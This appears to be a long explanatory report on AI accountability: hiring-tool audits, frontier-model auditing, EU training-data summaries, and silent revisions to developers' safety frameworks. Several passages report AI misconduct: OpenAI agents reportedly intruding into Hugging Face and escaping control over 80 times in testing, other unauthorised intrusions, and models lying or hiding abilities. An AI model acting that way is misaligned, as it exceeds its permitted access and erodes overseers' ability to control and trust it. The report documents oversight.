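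Most audits (83%) were missing the race or sex of some applicants. If the example above also included 20 people of unknown sex, and all of them were women whom the tool rejected, its selection rate for women would be 40 out of 120 and the ratio would fall from 0.8 to 0.67. The researchers calculated that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8 if all the applicants with missing data were assigned to one group in this way, which they acknowledge is an extreme assumption. If those applicants had the same mix of groups as the others, the figure would be 28%.

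One auditor labelled tools as having "passed" its standards even where most applicants' data were missing, and the researchers found no published audit in which it had failed a tool. Some of this freedom comes from the city's rules, which largely let the auditor decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it (Cen and Alur, 2024, *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*).

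The city could have corrected some of these faults by checking the audits itself. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reviewed how the city's consumer and worker protection agency had enforced the law over its first two years, and called the enforcement "ineffective". The agency had found one problem in 32 posted audits, whereas the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The agency had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. It also relied on complaints, but 75% of the test calls the Comptroller's staff made to the city's hotline never reached the agency. The agency has accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

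### Outside checks on the most advanced models

For the most capable AI models, outside testing has mostly depended on what a developer agrees to. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose to make it more systematic. They want auditors with secure access to confidential information to verify developers' safety claims and examine the company as a whole, including how it uses models internally and protects them from theft. They define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which differ mainly in how much the auditor has to take on trust:

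| Level | What distinguishes it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The best of current practice, with heavy reliance on information from the company | Proposed baseline for all frontier developers |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's word, a wider view of its risks | Near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions and a broader examination than AAL-2 | Not yet feasible |
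| AAL-4 | The auditor can rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

The scale would help readers because "audited" alone can describe anything from an afternoon with a chatbot to months inside the company. It also shows how modest today's checks are, since even the best cannot rule out that a developer deceived its auditor. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the conditions under which each audit's conclusions no longer hold, because a change to the model can make them misleading within days. They also recommend rules against shopping for a lenient auditor, waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors, and a body modelled on the PCAOB to oversee auditors. Several of them work for organisations that test AI models and would benefit from more demand for audits, but these recommendations would constrain those organisations too.

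The EU's AI Office is still deciding who should count as a suitable evaluator. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes a proposal that the Office presented to experts from 19 organisations in July 2026. Under the proposal, evaluators would be scored on their qualifications and independence, including whether they are free from the provider's "managerial, financial or operational influence". The Office published its current views in October and may still change them. The scores would cover both of DeAngelo's factors except for access, which depends on the provider. Apollo Research, for example, had access to GPT-6 Astra for only three days.

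The United States has a nearer deadline. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). The commitment follows from an accord that the six companies signed with President Trump in September, which *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes as voluntary. Standards for the companies' internal controls are due in January, so the companies may have to hire auditors before anyone has settled what the auditors should check against. If each company also picks and pays its own auditor, the arrangement will resemble Gujarat's old system. A company could reduce that worry by publishing the terms of the auditor's contract, especially those covering the auditor's access and right to publish.

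### Questions to ask about "independently tested"

A developer that writes "independently tested" has made a claim that readers can break into parts:

1. **Who chose and paid the tester?** Payment by the developer is normal and does not show that the tester was dishonest. It matters more if the developer could replace the tester after a bad result, or if nobody re-checks the tester's work.
2. **What access did the tester have?** Besides the time, the model version and the safeguards, check whether the tester saw the model's full reasoning and internal logs.
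3. **What was the scope?** A test for help with biological weapons does not support a general statement that the model is safe. The tester's own description of the scope is a better guide than the developer's summary.
4. **Who could publish?** A tester that can publish without the developer's approval is harder to silence. If the developer had a veto, readers see only the results it accepted, as with New York's unposted audits. A right to remove security-sensitive details is easier to justify than a right to block the conclusion.
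5. **What changed as a result?** The developer might have fixed a fault, delayed a release or corrected a number, and the best evidence of a fix is a second test by the same outsider. Anthropic's count of unauthorised intrusions rose from three to four after it began collecting transcripts for METR, so that outside check had an effect before METR had published anything.

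## The first public forms under the EU AI Act: training-data summaries

The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, but no outsider has to check it first. By late 2026 researchers had found 80 of these summaries, enough to see what developers do when a law gives them all the same form. A developer can publish the form with much of it empty, or fill in every field without telling readers anything they could use or check.

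### What the form covers

Article 53(1)(d) of the Act requires providers to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content, using a template from the AI Office. The summary is meant to help people with legitimate interests, such as copyright holders, enforce their rights. The template is meant as a "common minimal baseline", according to the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025).

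| Part of the form | What the provider must state | What a good answer lets a reader do |
|---|---|---|
| General information | Model, date on the EU market, languages, latest date of data collection, and a size band for text, images, audio and video | Compare models |
| Public datasets | Names of the large ones and a description of the rest | Search a named dataset for their own work |
| Private datasets | Whether it licensed data from rightsholders or got data from other third parties | Ask whether a deal covers their work |
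| Crawled websites | Names of its crawlers (programs that copy web pages), the period and the most relevant domain names | Look for the crawler in their server logs and block it |
| User data | Whether it trained on what people entered into the model or its other products | Change their privacy settings |
| Synthetic and other data | Which AI models generated training material, and any other sources | See which models influenced this one |
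| Data processing | How it respected opt-outs and removed illegal content | Test whether an opt-out works |

The opt-outs in the last row come from EU copyright law, which lets companies copy lawfully accessible works for automated analysis unless the rightsholder objects.

The field for domain names is the most demanding. Providers are supposed to list the top 10% of the domains they took content from, ranked by amount of content, as the digital-rights group Open Future explains in *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025). The size bands are much less informative. The top band for text, "more than 10 trillion tokens", includes both Google's Gemini 3 Pro and a small open model, SmolLM3, as Maynard points out in *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal*.

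### The first five documents

Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, assessed all the summaries they could find in January 2026. They started with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI and found none, although the duty to publish a summary had applied to new models since August 2025. They found four from smaller developers, and a file with a similar structure in the repository for Microsoft's Phi-4 model.

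The researchers divided the form into 242 items, such as whether the provider gives contact details or links to each dataset it names. They scored each item 1, 0.5 or 0 and multiplied the score by a weight for the item's importance. Items on clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness counted towards "transparency", and items on accessibility and comprehension counted towards "usefulness". The last column below is recalculated from the scores for each section of the form.

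| Document | Transparency | Usefulness | Usefulness if all sections counted equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus (Swiss AI Initiative) | 93% | 97% | 94% |
| Bielik (SpeakLeash) | 88% | 71% | 83% |
| Bria 3.2 (Bria AI) | 87% | 95% | 92% |
| SmolLM3 (Hugging Face) | 83% | 86% | 70% |
| Phi-4 (Microsoft) | 33% | 25% | 30% |

The Apertus team filled in every field and marked those that did not apply. Microsoft's file, titled "Data Summary", lacks whole sections. According to Blankvoort and colleagues, Microsoft answered a question about whether it had used public data for training with "Microsoft follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information". Microsoft could have given the same answer whether or not it had used public data.

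Microsoft never labelled the file as a summary under the Act, and the researchers were unsure whether it was meant as one. Microsoft released Phi-4 in December 2024, so it has until August 2027 to publish a summary. The low score therefore isn't evidence of a breach, but it does show that a reader who mistook the file for the official form would learn little from it.

The larger companies had published a few sentences about their training data elsewhere. Open Future collected these passages from the documents for OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 3 and Mistral's new models. All three companies said they had used public internet data, third-party data and user data, and none named a dataset. Yet all three had signed the Code of Practice, which rests on the same legal duties.

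### What the scores measure

The last column of the table differs from the published usefulness scores because of how the researchers combined the sections. SmolLM3 scored 58%, 91%, 100%, 0% and 100% in the five sections that applied to it, an average of about 70%. The study's preprint describes the overall score as an average of this kind, but its table gives 86%.

This probably reflects a different calculation rather than an arithmetic error. The *Methodology* of the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, where Blankvoort and Pandit work, divides all the points a document earned by the maximum it could have earned. The weights and percentages imply that SmolLM3 earned 144.5 of 168 points, which matches the published 86.01%. It scored zero on synthetic data, but that section was worth only 12 points, compared with 84 for data processing.

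SmolLM3 scores 15 points higher than Bielik on usefulness with the lab's calculation, but 14 points lower if all sections count equally. The gap between Apertus and Phi-4 is large either way. Readers can therefore rely on large differences between these grades, but not on small ones.

A bigger limitation is that the scores don't measure whether a description of the data is true. The lab assumes a description is correct unless something else in the document contradicts it. The teams behind Apertus, Bielik and SmolLM3 said they had not trained on user data, so they had nothing further to describe and scored 100% for transparency in that section. Mistral later said it had used such data and scored 73% because its description was vague. A provider that falsely answered "no" would also have scored 100%.

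The scores don't directly measure legal compliance either. The researchers counted optional fields as compulsory to reward providers that went further, so a provider can lose points for omitting something the law doesn't require. One researcher scored each document and another checked the result with them. They recorded no disagreements, but having two people score separately would have better shown how subjective the scores are.

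### From five documents to eighty

By 7 August 2026, five days after enforcement began, the AI Accountability Lab had found 39 summaries and evaluated 38 (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, 2026). The average grade was about C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness. The lab's running list, *GPAI Training Transparency*, later reached 80 summaries, 64 of them graded. That growth partly reflects Microsoft's older and smaller models, since 12 of the 16 summaries awaiting a grade are Microsoft's.

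The latest grades for five of the companies that had published nothing in January are very similar:

| Company | Summaries graded | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 | C+ | D+ |
| Google | 2 | C+ | C |
| Anthropic | 8 | C, with one C+ | D+ |
| Meta | 3 | C | D+ |
| Mistral | 5 | C | C |

A C+ requires at least 60% of the points, a C 50% and a D+ 40%. The French developer Pleias got an A+ for both transparency and usefulness.

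The dates on the forms suggest that enforcement prompted many companies to file. OpenAI placed GPT-5.2 on the EU market on 11 December 2025, but its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is dated 30 July 2026, 231 days later and three days before the AI Office could start enforcing the rules. OpenAI dated the form for GPT-6 Astra one day before the model's release.

Even a published form can be hard to find. The AI Accountability Lab reports that OpenAI put its summaries on a general help page about the AI Act instead of with the models' other documentation. Its researchers found Google's, Anthropic's and Mistral's dedicated pages more or less by accident. The Act has no central register for these summaries, so a rightsholder has to search each company's website.

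The difficulty of searching also makes the lab's count of missing summaries less certain. The count was 20 in August and later rose to 46, but this doesn't mean that compliance got worse, because companies released more models in the meantime and the lab had announced that it would treat some closely related models as needing separate summaries. For example, it lists a summary for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite as missing, but Google names that model in its form for the whole Gemini 3 Pro family. Google may be wrong to cover so many models with one form, but it has published a form that it presents as covering this one. Claude Opus 4.5 looks like a clearer case, since Anthropic released it in November 2025 and the researchers found no summary for it.

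### Three companies' answers

The forms let readers compare what different companies wrote in the same field. The table below draws on OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) and Mistral AI's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers the small model Ministral 3 3B.

| Field | OpenAI | Google | Mistral |
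|---|---|---|---|
| Large public datasets | Common Crawl | No names, only sectors such as education and law | Common Crawl |
| Names of crawlers | GPTBot | A link to a list | "NA" |
| Most relevant domain names | No names, only kinds of site | No names, only kinds of site | No names, only kinds of site |
| Models that generated synthetic data | GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 and unnamed others | The Gemini 3 family and possibly unnamed others | Mistral Small 3.1, Mistral Medium 3 and unnamed others |

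All three companies filled in the field for domain names, but none named a domain. OpenAI mentions types of sources such as technical repositories, government resources and "community and general-interest sites". The owner of a gardening forum can't tell from this whether OpenAI copied the forum, and it's hard to think of any evidence the owner could find that would prove the answer false.

OpenAI's answer about its crawler is much better. The forum's owner can search the server's logs for GPTBot and disallow it in robots.txt, the file that gives crawlers a website's instructions. If GPTBot kept visiting, the owner would have evidence against OpenAI's claim that its crawler follows those instructions. Google also tells publishers about Google-Extended, a setting that controls whether certain Gemini models may train on their pages. Mistral confirms that it used crawlers but doesn't name them,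 so a site owner can't block them by name.

OpenAI and Mistral both name Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages released in dated versions, but neither gives the version. This makes the disclosure less useful to publishers, who could look up their own pages if they knew the version.

OpenAI names GPTBot as its only crawler and gives the period of collection as "approximately March 2013 – May 2026". This can't be literally true, because OpenAI was founded in 2015 and announced GPTBot in 2023. In the form for GPT-5.2, which also names only GPTBot, the period starts in 2018. OpenAI may have included pages that other organisations crawled earlier, or given the dates when the pages first appeared. Either explanation would be innocent, but the answer would then not describe what GPTBot did. Readers can spot the problem only because OpenAI gave dates. They couldn't find a similar mistake in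 a description as vague as "community and general-interest sites".

The answers on user data are also easy to misread. OpenAI and Mistral both answered "no" when asked whether they had trained on people's interactions with the model, and "yes" for interactions with their other products, which in OpenAI's case include ChatGPT. The "no" is reasonable because a new model has hardly any users before its release. But someone who read only that answer might wrongly conclude that OpenAI doesn't train on people's chats.

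Mistral's grades show that a form can look complete but have poor content. The AI Accountability Lab's *Ministral 3 3B* (2026) evaluation gives the document as a whole, including its structure and how it was provided, 85% for transparency, but gives the section on crawled data only 40%. Mistral also dated the form 31 July 2025, four months before the model's release. The lab lists the form as July 2026, so the 2025 date is probably a mistake.

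### The same companies under California's law

A California law, AB 2013, also requires developers to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data, but it doesn't provide a tick-box form. The summary must cover, among other things, the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points and the period of collection.

Johnston's *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?* compares Anthropic's disclosure with these requirements. The law accepts general ranges for the number of data points, and Anthropic wrote that it uses datasets "comprising billions of tokens". The phrase is technically true, but Johnston estimates that it understates the amount by a factor of at least 10,000, since Meta trained a model on 15 trillion tokens in 2024. The EU template requires developers to choose between size bands, and OpenAI ticked the one for more than 10 trillion tokens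 of text.

The contrast on dates is similar. In California, Anthropic referred readers to each model's system card for the period in which it collected public data, but Johnston didn't find the period in the card for Claude Opus 4.7. In its EU summaries, Anthropic gives a date for each model, though the AI Accountability Lab complains that the company says only that "some data" was collected up to then. Companies seem to find it harder to leave out a specific fact when a form has a field for it, even if they hedge.

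The Californian law also requires developers to say whether the datasets include aggregate consumer information. Anthropic answered that they may, to the extent that its sources contain such information, an answer that would be true of any dataset.

Johnston's main complaint is that a detection program classified Anthropic's whole disclosure as AI-written. That alone doesn't make the disclosure inaccurate. A more informative test was to ask Claude to write a deliberately vague disclosure for an imaginary AI company. Some of the phrases it produced were nearly identical to Anthropic's. If a model can write a passage without any facts about the company, the passage gives readers almost no evidence about what the company did.

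Johnston found that OpenAI's and xAI's Californian disclosures were similarly vague, while Anthropic's was the longest and, by many measures, the most detailed. xAI has sued to block California's law, arguing that it violates the US Constitution by compelling speech.

### Why developers write so little

Developers do have reasons to withhold details of their training data. The mix of data helps distinguish competing models, and Mistral used to refuse outright to discuss its own. Stanford CRFM's *Mistral Transparency Report* quotes the company as keeping its training datasets "proprietary". The Commission accepted part of this argument when it designed the template, which asks for size bands instead of exact figures and doesn't require the proportion of data from each source.

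Open Future doubts that a full answer would reveal valuable secrets, because it believes all the big developers train on roughly the same public data. If so, their lists of domains would look nearly identical. This is plausible but hard to verify while nobody publishes a list. The argument also applies only to public data, and a company's private data deals could still be commercially sensitive.

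Lawsuits probably explain more of the vagueness. Reddit sued Anthropic in 2025 for allegedly scraping its users' comments, and Anthropic agreed to a $1.5 billion settlement over its use of books. Other potential claimants could use a list of domains to decide whether to sue. The same worry may explain an oddity in the section on licences. Google's form has boxes only for "yes" and "no", but OpenAI's and Mistral's have a third, "other", which both companies ticked before describing deals for access to data. A company that argues in court that it needs no licence may not want to call its deals licences. The vagueness is therefore understandable, but the summary is meant to help rightsholders enforce their rights.

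*How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort et al., 2026) argues that well-funded companies can complete a form that small teams have completed. This is a good answer to complaints about the workload, but a weaker one to concerns about legal risk. Bria AI, for instance, reports training only on licensed data, so it had little to disclose and faced little legal risk in disclosing it.

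Unclear rules were a better excuse early in 2026 than they are now. In January, Google and OpenAI told journalists that they were still working out what the law required. Digital Watch's *AI firms fall short of EU transparency rules on training data* reported that the Commission was also still assessing which newer models were covered immediately. It remains debatable when a variant of a model needs its own summary, but that doesn't explain why a company would leave domain names out of a summary it has decided to file.

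### The AI Office's first requests for information

On 24 August 2026, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents such providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the requests were titled "Simple request for information". Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received a request.

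Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, described two sets of questions in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* (2026). The larger set, on copyright, went to 30 or more companies. The Commission chose developers that had not published the training-data form or had not replied to its informal questions on copyright.

The other set went to some developers of the most advanced models. The Commission wanted to know:

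- how they protect their models, digitally and physically, against theft by people or by AI;
- how much access they give to outside evaluators;
- what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders;
- how they monitor the use of a model after release.

Some such developers did not receive these questions because the Commission had already been in close contact with them for months, so not being asked is weak evidence of good conduct. Virkkunen did not name the recipients, and Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral did not immediately respond when Euractiv asked whether they had received the questions.

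If a company doesn't answer, the Commission can send a second request and then fine it for failing to reply. According to Mondaq's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data*, the Commission does not plan to audit the content of the summaries, but it can act on complaints and on alerts from a panel of independent experts. Mätzler notes that the AI Office has opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. A publisher that finds GPTBot in its logs despite an opt-out could cite those logs in a complaint.

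The Commission's choice of which companies to send copyright questions may have encouraged developers to file summaries, but not to add detail. A developer that had published a vague form and replied to informal questions apparently had no reason to expect a request. Later filings are consistent with this. In early August, the lab could find a summary from only one Chinese provider, MiniMax. The lab's later list also includes ByteDance, DeepSeek and Tencent, with grades between C+ and D. The requests may have prompted these companies to file, although they may have been preparing forms anyway.

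OpenAI dated its form for GPT-6 Astra nine days after the requests went out. The form's answer on domain names matches the one in OpenAI's July form for GPT-5.2 word for word.

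## Promises about future conduct and how they are revised

In a safety framework, a developer mostly says what it will do, which is harder to check than the past actions developers mostly report in the EU's training-data form. If a developer reports that it tested a model in May, an inspector could ask for the logs. If it promises to test its next model, there are no logs yet, so readers can only judge whether anyone will be able to tell later that the developer broke the promise, and whether the promise will still be in the document by then.

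Reports and promises are easy to confuse because developers write many promises in the present tense. "We test every model before release" is a report in a system card but a promise in a safety framework, which describes standing practice. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of how these frameworks change, counts such sentences as the strongest kind of promise.

### How to read a promise

One weak part can make a whole promise worthless, so it helps to look at each part separately:

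- the actor: a named officer or committee is easier to hold responsible than "we";
- the trigger: "within 30 days of release" sets a date, while "as appropriate" lets the developer decide whether the duty ever arises;
- the verb: Zhu ranks "must", "will" and "commit to" highest, then "intend", "aim" and "expect", then "may", "could" and "consider", and finally "recommend" and "encourage";
- the consequence: a developer that breaks the promise might have to delay a release or tell a regulator, or nothing might happen.

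Small differences in wording also affect what a developer has promised. Under Zhu's rules, a promise to test for "serious dangers, including cyberattacks" guarantees a test for cyberattacks, but "for example, cyberattacks" does not. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) found that most developers use phrases like "may consider" for decisions as important as pausing development, and that it was unclear who would have the final say.

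A strong verb can hide a weak promise. In its February 2026 framework, which Zhu quotes, Microsoft promises that at least every twelve months it will have "an explicit discussion on how this framework may need to be improved". The verb is "will" and the trigger is a date, but ten minutes at the end of a meeting would be enough to keep the promise, and no outsider could tell whether the discussion took place. A testable version might be:

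> By 1 February each year, the officer responsible for this framework will publish every change that staff or outside reviewers proposed during the year, with a decision and a reason for each. If the list is late, Microsoft will not release any new model covered by this framework until the list is published.

Anyone could spot a breach of this promise by checking the dates, although an inspector would still have to check that the list is complete. Microsoft might reasonably think the second sentence too harsh. It could instead promise a public explanation within a week, which would still be testable.

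A testable promise can also be lax. In August 2025, xAI said it would not deploy a model that lied half the time or more on MASK, a test of whether models lie. But because the limit was a number, outsiders noticed when xAI released a coding model that scored 71.9% a week later, as Gallagher recounts in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. xAI argued that the limit did not apply to a coding model. In June 2026, according to Zhu, the company replaced the number with unspecified "risk acceptance criteria" and published no account of the change.

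### Measuring silent revisions

A silent revision is a material change to a published commitment that the developer does not identify in its account of the revision. Zhu collected the public versions of twelve developers' frameworks to measure how common silent revisions are. Seven of the developers had issued at least two versions, and Zhu traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive versions.

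A change counts as material if it alters the commitment's scope, its trigger or threshold, who acts, how strong the obligation is, what the developer will disclose, or what follows from a result. Rewording that keeps the same force does not count. If a change strengthens a commitment in one way but weakens it in another, Zhu counts it as a weakening.

Zhu then compared each material change with the developer's changelog, announcement or other account. The question was whether someone who read only that account would learn that this commitment had changed, and in which direction. Three real changes show the possible answers:

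| What changed | What the developer's account said | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, 2026: for a high-risk model, "Do not release" became "Deploy with mitigations" | Exactly that | Announced |
| Google DeepMind, 2025: a threshold for AI speeding up AI research lost its example of a doubling and its baseline years, 2020–2024 | Such definitions had been "sharpened" | Partly announced |
| OpenAI, 2025: a promise to keep enabling external research and government access shrank to an optional clause on outside evaluation | Nothing | Silent |

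The partly announced changes can count either way, so Zhu calculates two rates:

strict rate = (silent + partly announced) / all material changes

lenient rate = silent / all material changes

OpenAI's 2025 revision contained 42 material changes. The company announced 18, partly announced 14 and did not announce 10. The strict rate, which counts partly announced changes as unannounced, is therefore 24/42, or 57%. The lenient rate, which counts only the changes that were not announced at all, is 10/42, or 24%.

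Developers published an account of the changes for eight of the twelve revisions, and the other four were all xAI's. The eight contained 392 material changes, of which 64% were silent by the strict standard and 30% by the lenient one. The 34% counted as silent only by the strict standard were changes where the developer named the topic but didn't say what had changed. The strict rate ranged from 48% for a Google DeepMind revision to 86% for Microsoft's, whose changelog had six items for 21 changes.

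Both rates depend on whether one counts changes by promise or by section. If a developer rewrites a section containing three promises and mentions none of the changes, that could count as three silent changes or one. When Zhu counted by section, and treated a section as announced if the developer's account identified any change in it, the rates fell to 49% and 20%.

Across all twelve revisions, developers materially changed 306 existing commitments. They weakened 230 of these (75%), counting those they removed or moved to a companion document or a list of recommendations. These figures exclude 173 commitments that developers added. If each addition counted as a strengthening, weakenings would make up only 48% of all changes, so the 75% does not show that the frameworks became weaker overall.

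Developers were also less open about weakenings than about strengthenings. By the strict standard, 70% of weakenings were silent (130 of 187), compared with 52% of strengthenings (28 of 54). By the lenient standard the gap almost disappears, at 33% and 30%. Developers apparently mentioned the topic of a weakened promise about as often as that of a strengthened one, but were less likely to make clear how the promise had changed. Zhu calculates that chance would produce such a gap in the strict rates only about 2% of the time. That figure is probably too low, because the calculation treats every change as independent, and changes in the same revision share a changelog.

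Many of the omissions may have an innocent explanation. Changelog writers record the changes they meant to make, theme by theme, and may not notice every promise that changed. This does not explain why weakenings went unmentioned more often, but Zhu draws no conclusion about intent.

The study's main weakness is that language models did most of the coding. Claude models helped with the first pass and ran the reliability checks, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, is one of the companies studied. Zhu was the only human to review the results, and had also written the rules and formed the hypothesis. Two other Claude models recoded a sample of 50 commitments. They agreed closely with Zhu on which changes were material, but agreed only 76% of the time on whether a change was announced, partly announced or silent.

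This uncertainty affects the lenient rate most. It fell from 53% to 30% when Zhu re-examined the disputed cases, while the strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%. It is therefore fairly safe to conclude that developers did not clearly announce most material changes, but it is much less clear how many they failed to mention at all. No similar study of other industries exists to show whether 64% is unusual.

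### Why a marked-up comparison reveals more than reasons

A developer can explain honestly and at length why it changed a framework without telling readers which promises changed. In its account of version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in February 2026, Anthropic took about 14,300 words to explain why it had loosened promises that applied regardless of what its competitors did. Yet 58 of the 86 material changes were undisclosed by the strict standard, and 27 by the lenient one. For example, the account did not mention that Anthropic had dropped a promise to maintain a list of abilities that might need stronger safeguards.

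A redline is a copy of the new version with every deletion and insertion marked, so no change can be left out. Anthropic published one for the next revision, from version 3.0 to 3.1, which Zhu traced separately. Five of the 61 commitments had changed materially, and the redline marked all five. With only the changelog and version history, two of the five would have counted as silent changes under the strict standard.

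Redlines have drawbacks too. This one contained 15 edits, six of them editorial, and did not show whether a change strengthened or weakened a promise. Reasons help readers judge that, so the best account includes both a redline and reasons. California's law requires a developer to give reasons for a material change, but not to list each changed commitment. The strict rate was 60% for the three revisions before the law took effect and 67% for the five after it. Eight revisions are too few to show the law's effect, but there is no sign that it reduced silence. Zhu proposes requiring developers to list every material change and its direction.

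Readers can compare two versions of a document in seconds with most word processors, but they need the old file, so it is worth saving a dated copy of any promise that matters. Anthropic has withdrawn three earlier versions of its Frontier Compliance Framework, which it wrote for SB 53, so readers can see the changelog but cannot check it against the old texts. Meta once replaced its framework with a different text under the same version number, and the new text covered a narrower range of models.

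### How far to trust a scorecard

Outsiders also score frameworks, so readers don't have to compare dozens of pages themselves. Stelling and colleagues assessed twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A developer could have scored 54% by combining the best practices already adopted in the industry for each criterion.

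The low scores partly reflect a demanding benchmark. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that low scores may be natural in a young field, since aviation and nuclear power had decades to develop their practices. Three of the researchers helped write the risk-management framework that the criteria are based on. Like the STREAM scores for test reports, these scores measure the document, not how careful the developer is.

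Sustainability ratings show how much the choice of scorer can matter. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six agencies' ratings of the same companies. The correlation between two agencies' ratings averaged 0.54, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The paper attributed 56% of the disagreement to how agencies measured the same topics, 38% to which topics they covered, and 6% to how they weighted them. It also found that an agency's overall opinion of a company seemed to influence the scores it gave on individual topics.

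Scorers of safety frameworks all read the same public texts, so they may disagree less about measurement, but they still have to make judgements. If a framework mentions a risk officer without describing the role, one scorer might give it a quarter of the points and another none. Stelling and colleagues publish a quotation and their reasoning for each of the 780 scores, so readers can check the ones they care about. A low score on a criterion like "names an executive responsible for risk" is more useful than a developer's rank. A gap of a few points between two developers may depend mostly on who did the scoring.

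Scores also go out of date. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI have all published new versions of their commitments in 2026, so the 2025 scores cover promises that some of these companies no longer make.

### A dispute over whether OpenAI kept its framework

In February 2026, The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by breaking its own safety framework. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it classed as "High" for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI had promised safeguards at this level against misalignment, such as a model deceiving its developers or hiding its abilities, and that it did not appear to have put them in place.

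In *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, Nolan (2026) reports that OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. The company called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI's tests and internal experts had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, replied that the wording did not look ambiguous to him.

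The dispute is about what triggers the promise. OpenAI may have intended its interpretation all along, but it explained that interpretation in the system card for the model it applied to, without first updating the framework. For a reader who had understood the promise differently, this had the same effect as a silent revision.

The extra condition is also hard to check. OpenAI acknowledges that it has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relies on substitute tests. The Midas Project objects that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. That is a reason for doubt, but it does not prove that GPT-5.3-Codex met OpenAI's condition, because nobody outside the company knows the exact threshold. In July, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, Fortune (2026) reported that experts were again questioning whether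 the company had properly implemented these safeguards.

The Midas Project's second complaint, made in September, is easier to check. In May, OpenAI had published a Frontier Governance Framework to meet its legal duties. The company promised to assess each new model for four dangers (cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control) and to assign each danger a risk tier from one to three. But Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that the system cards for three later releases, including GPT-6 Astra, contain no tiers. Anyone can confirm this by searching the cards.

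OpenAI again said it was confident that it complied. It described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach and the newer document as explaining how its practices fit the rules. Its cards cover some of the same topics, including Astra's cyber and biological abilities. The company could also have assigned the tiers without publishing them, in which case the question would be what SB 53 requires it to publish. However, The Midas Project points out that the Preparedness Framework has no assessment for loss of control, so it cannot fully replace the newer document.

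In February, the California attorney general's office, which enforces SB 53, would not say whether it was investigating. In November it sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face intrusion. Its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies". The title page cites the state's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws, not SB 53, so the case may not settle The Midas Project's complaints.

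According to California's complaint, OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, a figure the lawsuit made public. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI claims to have learned of the intrusion only when Hugging Face informed it, which conflicts with the company's July statement that its own security team had discovered the activity. No court has yet tested these allegations. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that OpenAI told the Associated Press the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified.

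### When a framework should change

Developers write safety frameworks for abilities that do not exist yet, so some of their thresholds will turn out to be wrong. A test may become too easy, or researchers may learn that a danger depends on a different ability. A developer that could never revise its framework would have to keep running useless tests, or would promise very little in the first place. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* announcement says the company expects its approach to change as models, tests and regulations do. The policy writer Dean Ball, whom Gallagher cites, defends SB 53's lack of fixed standards on similar grounds.

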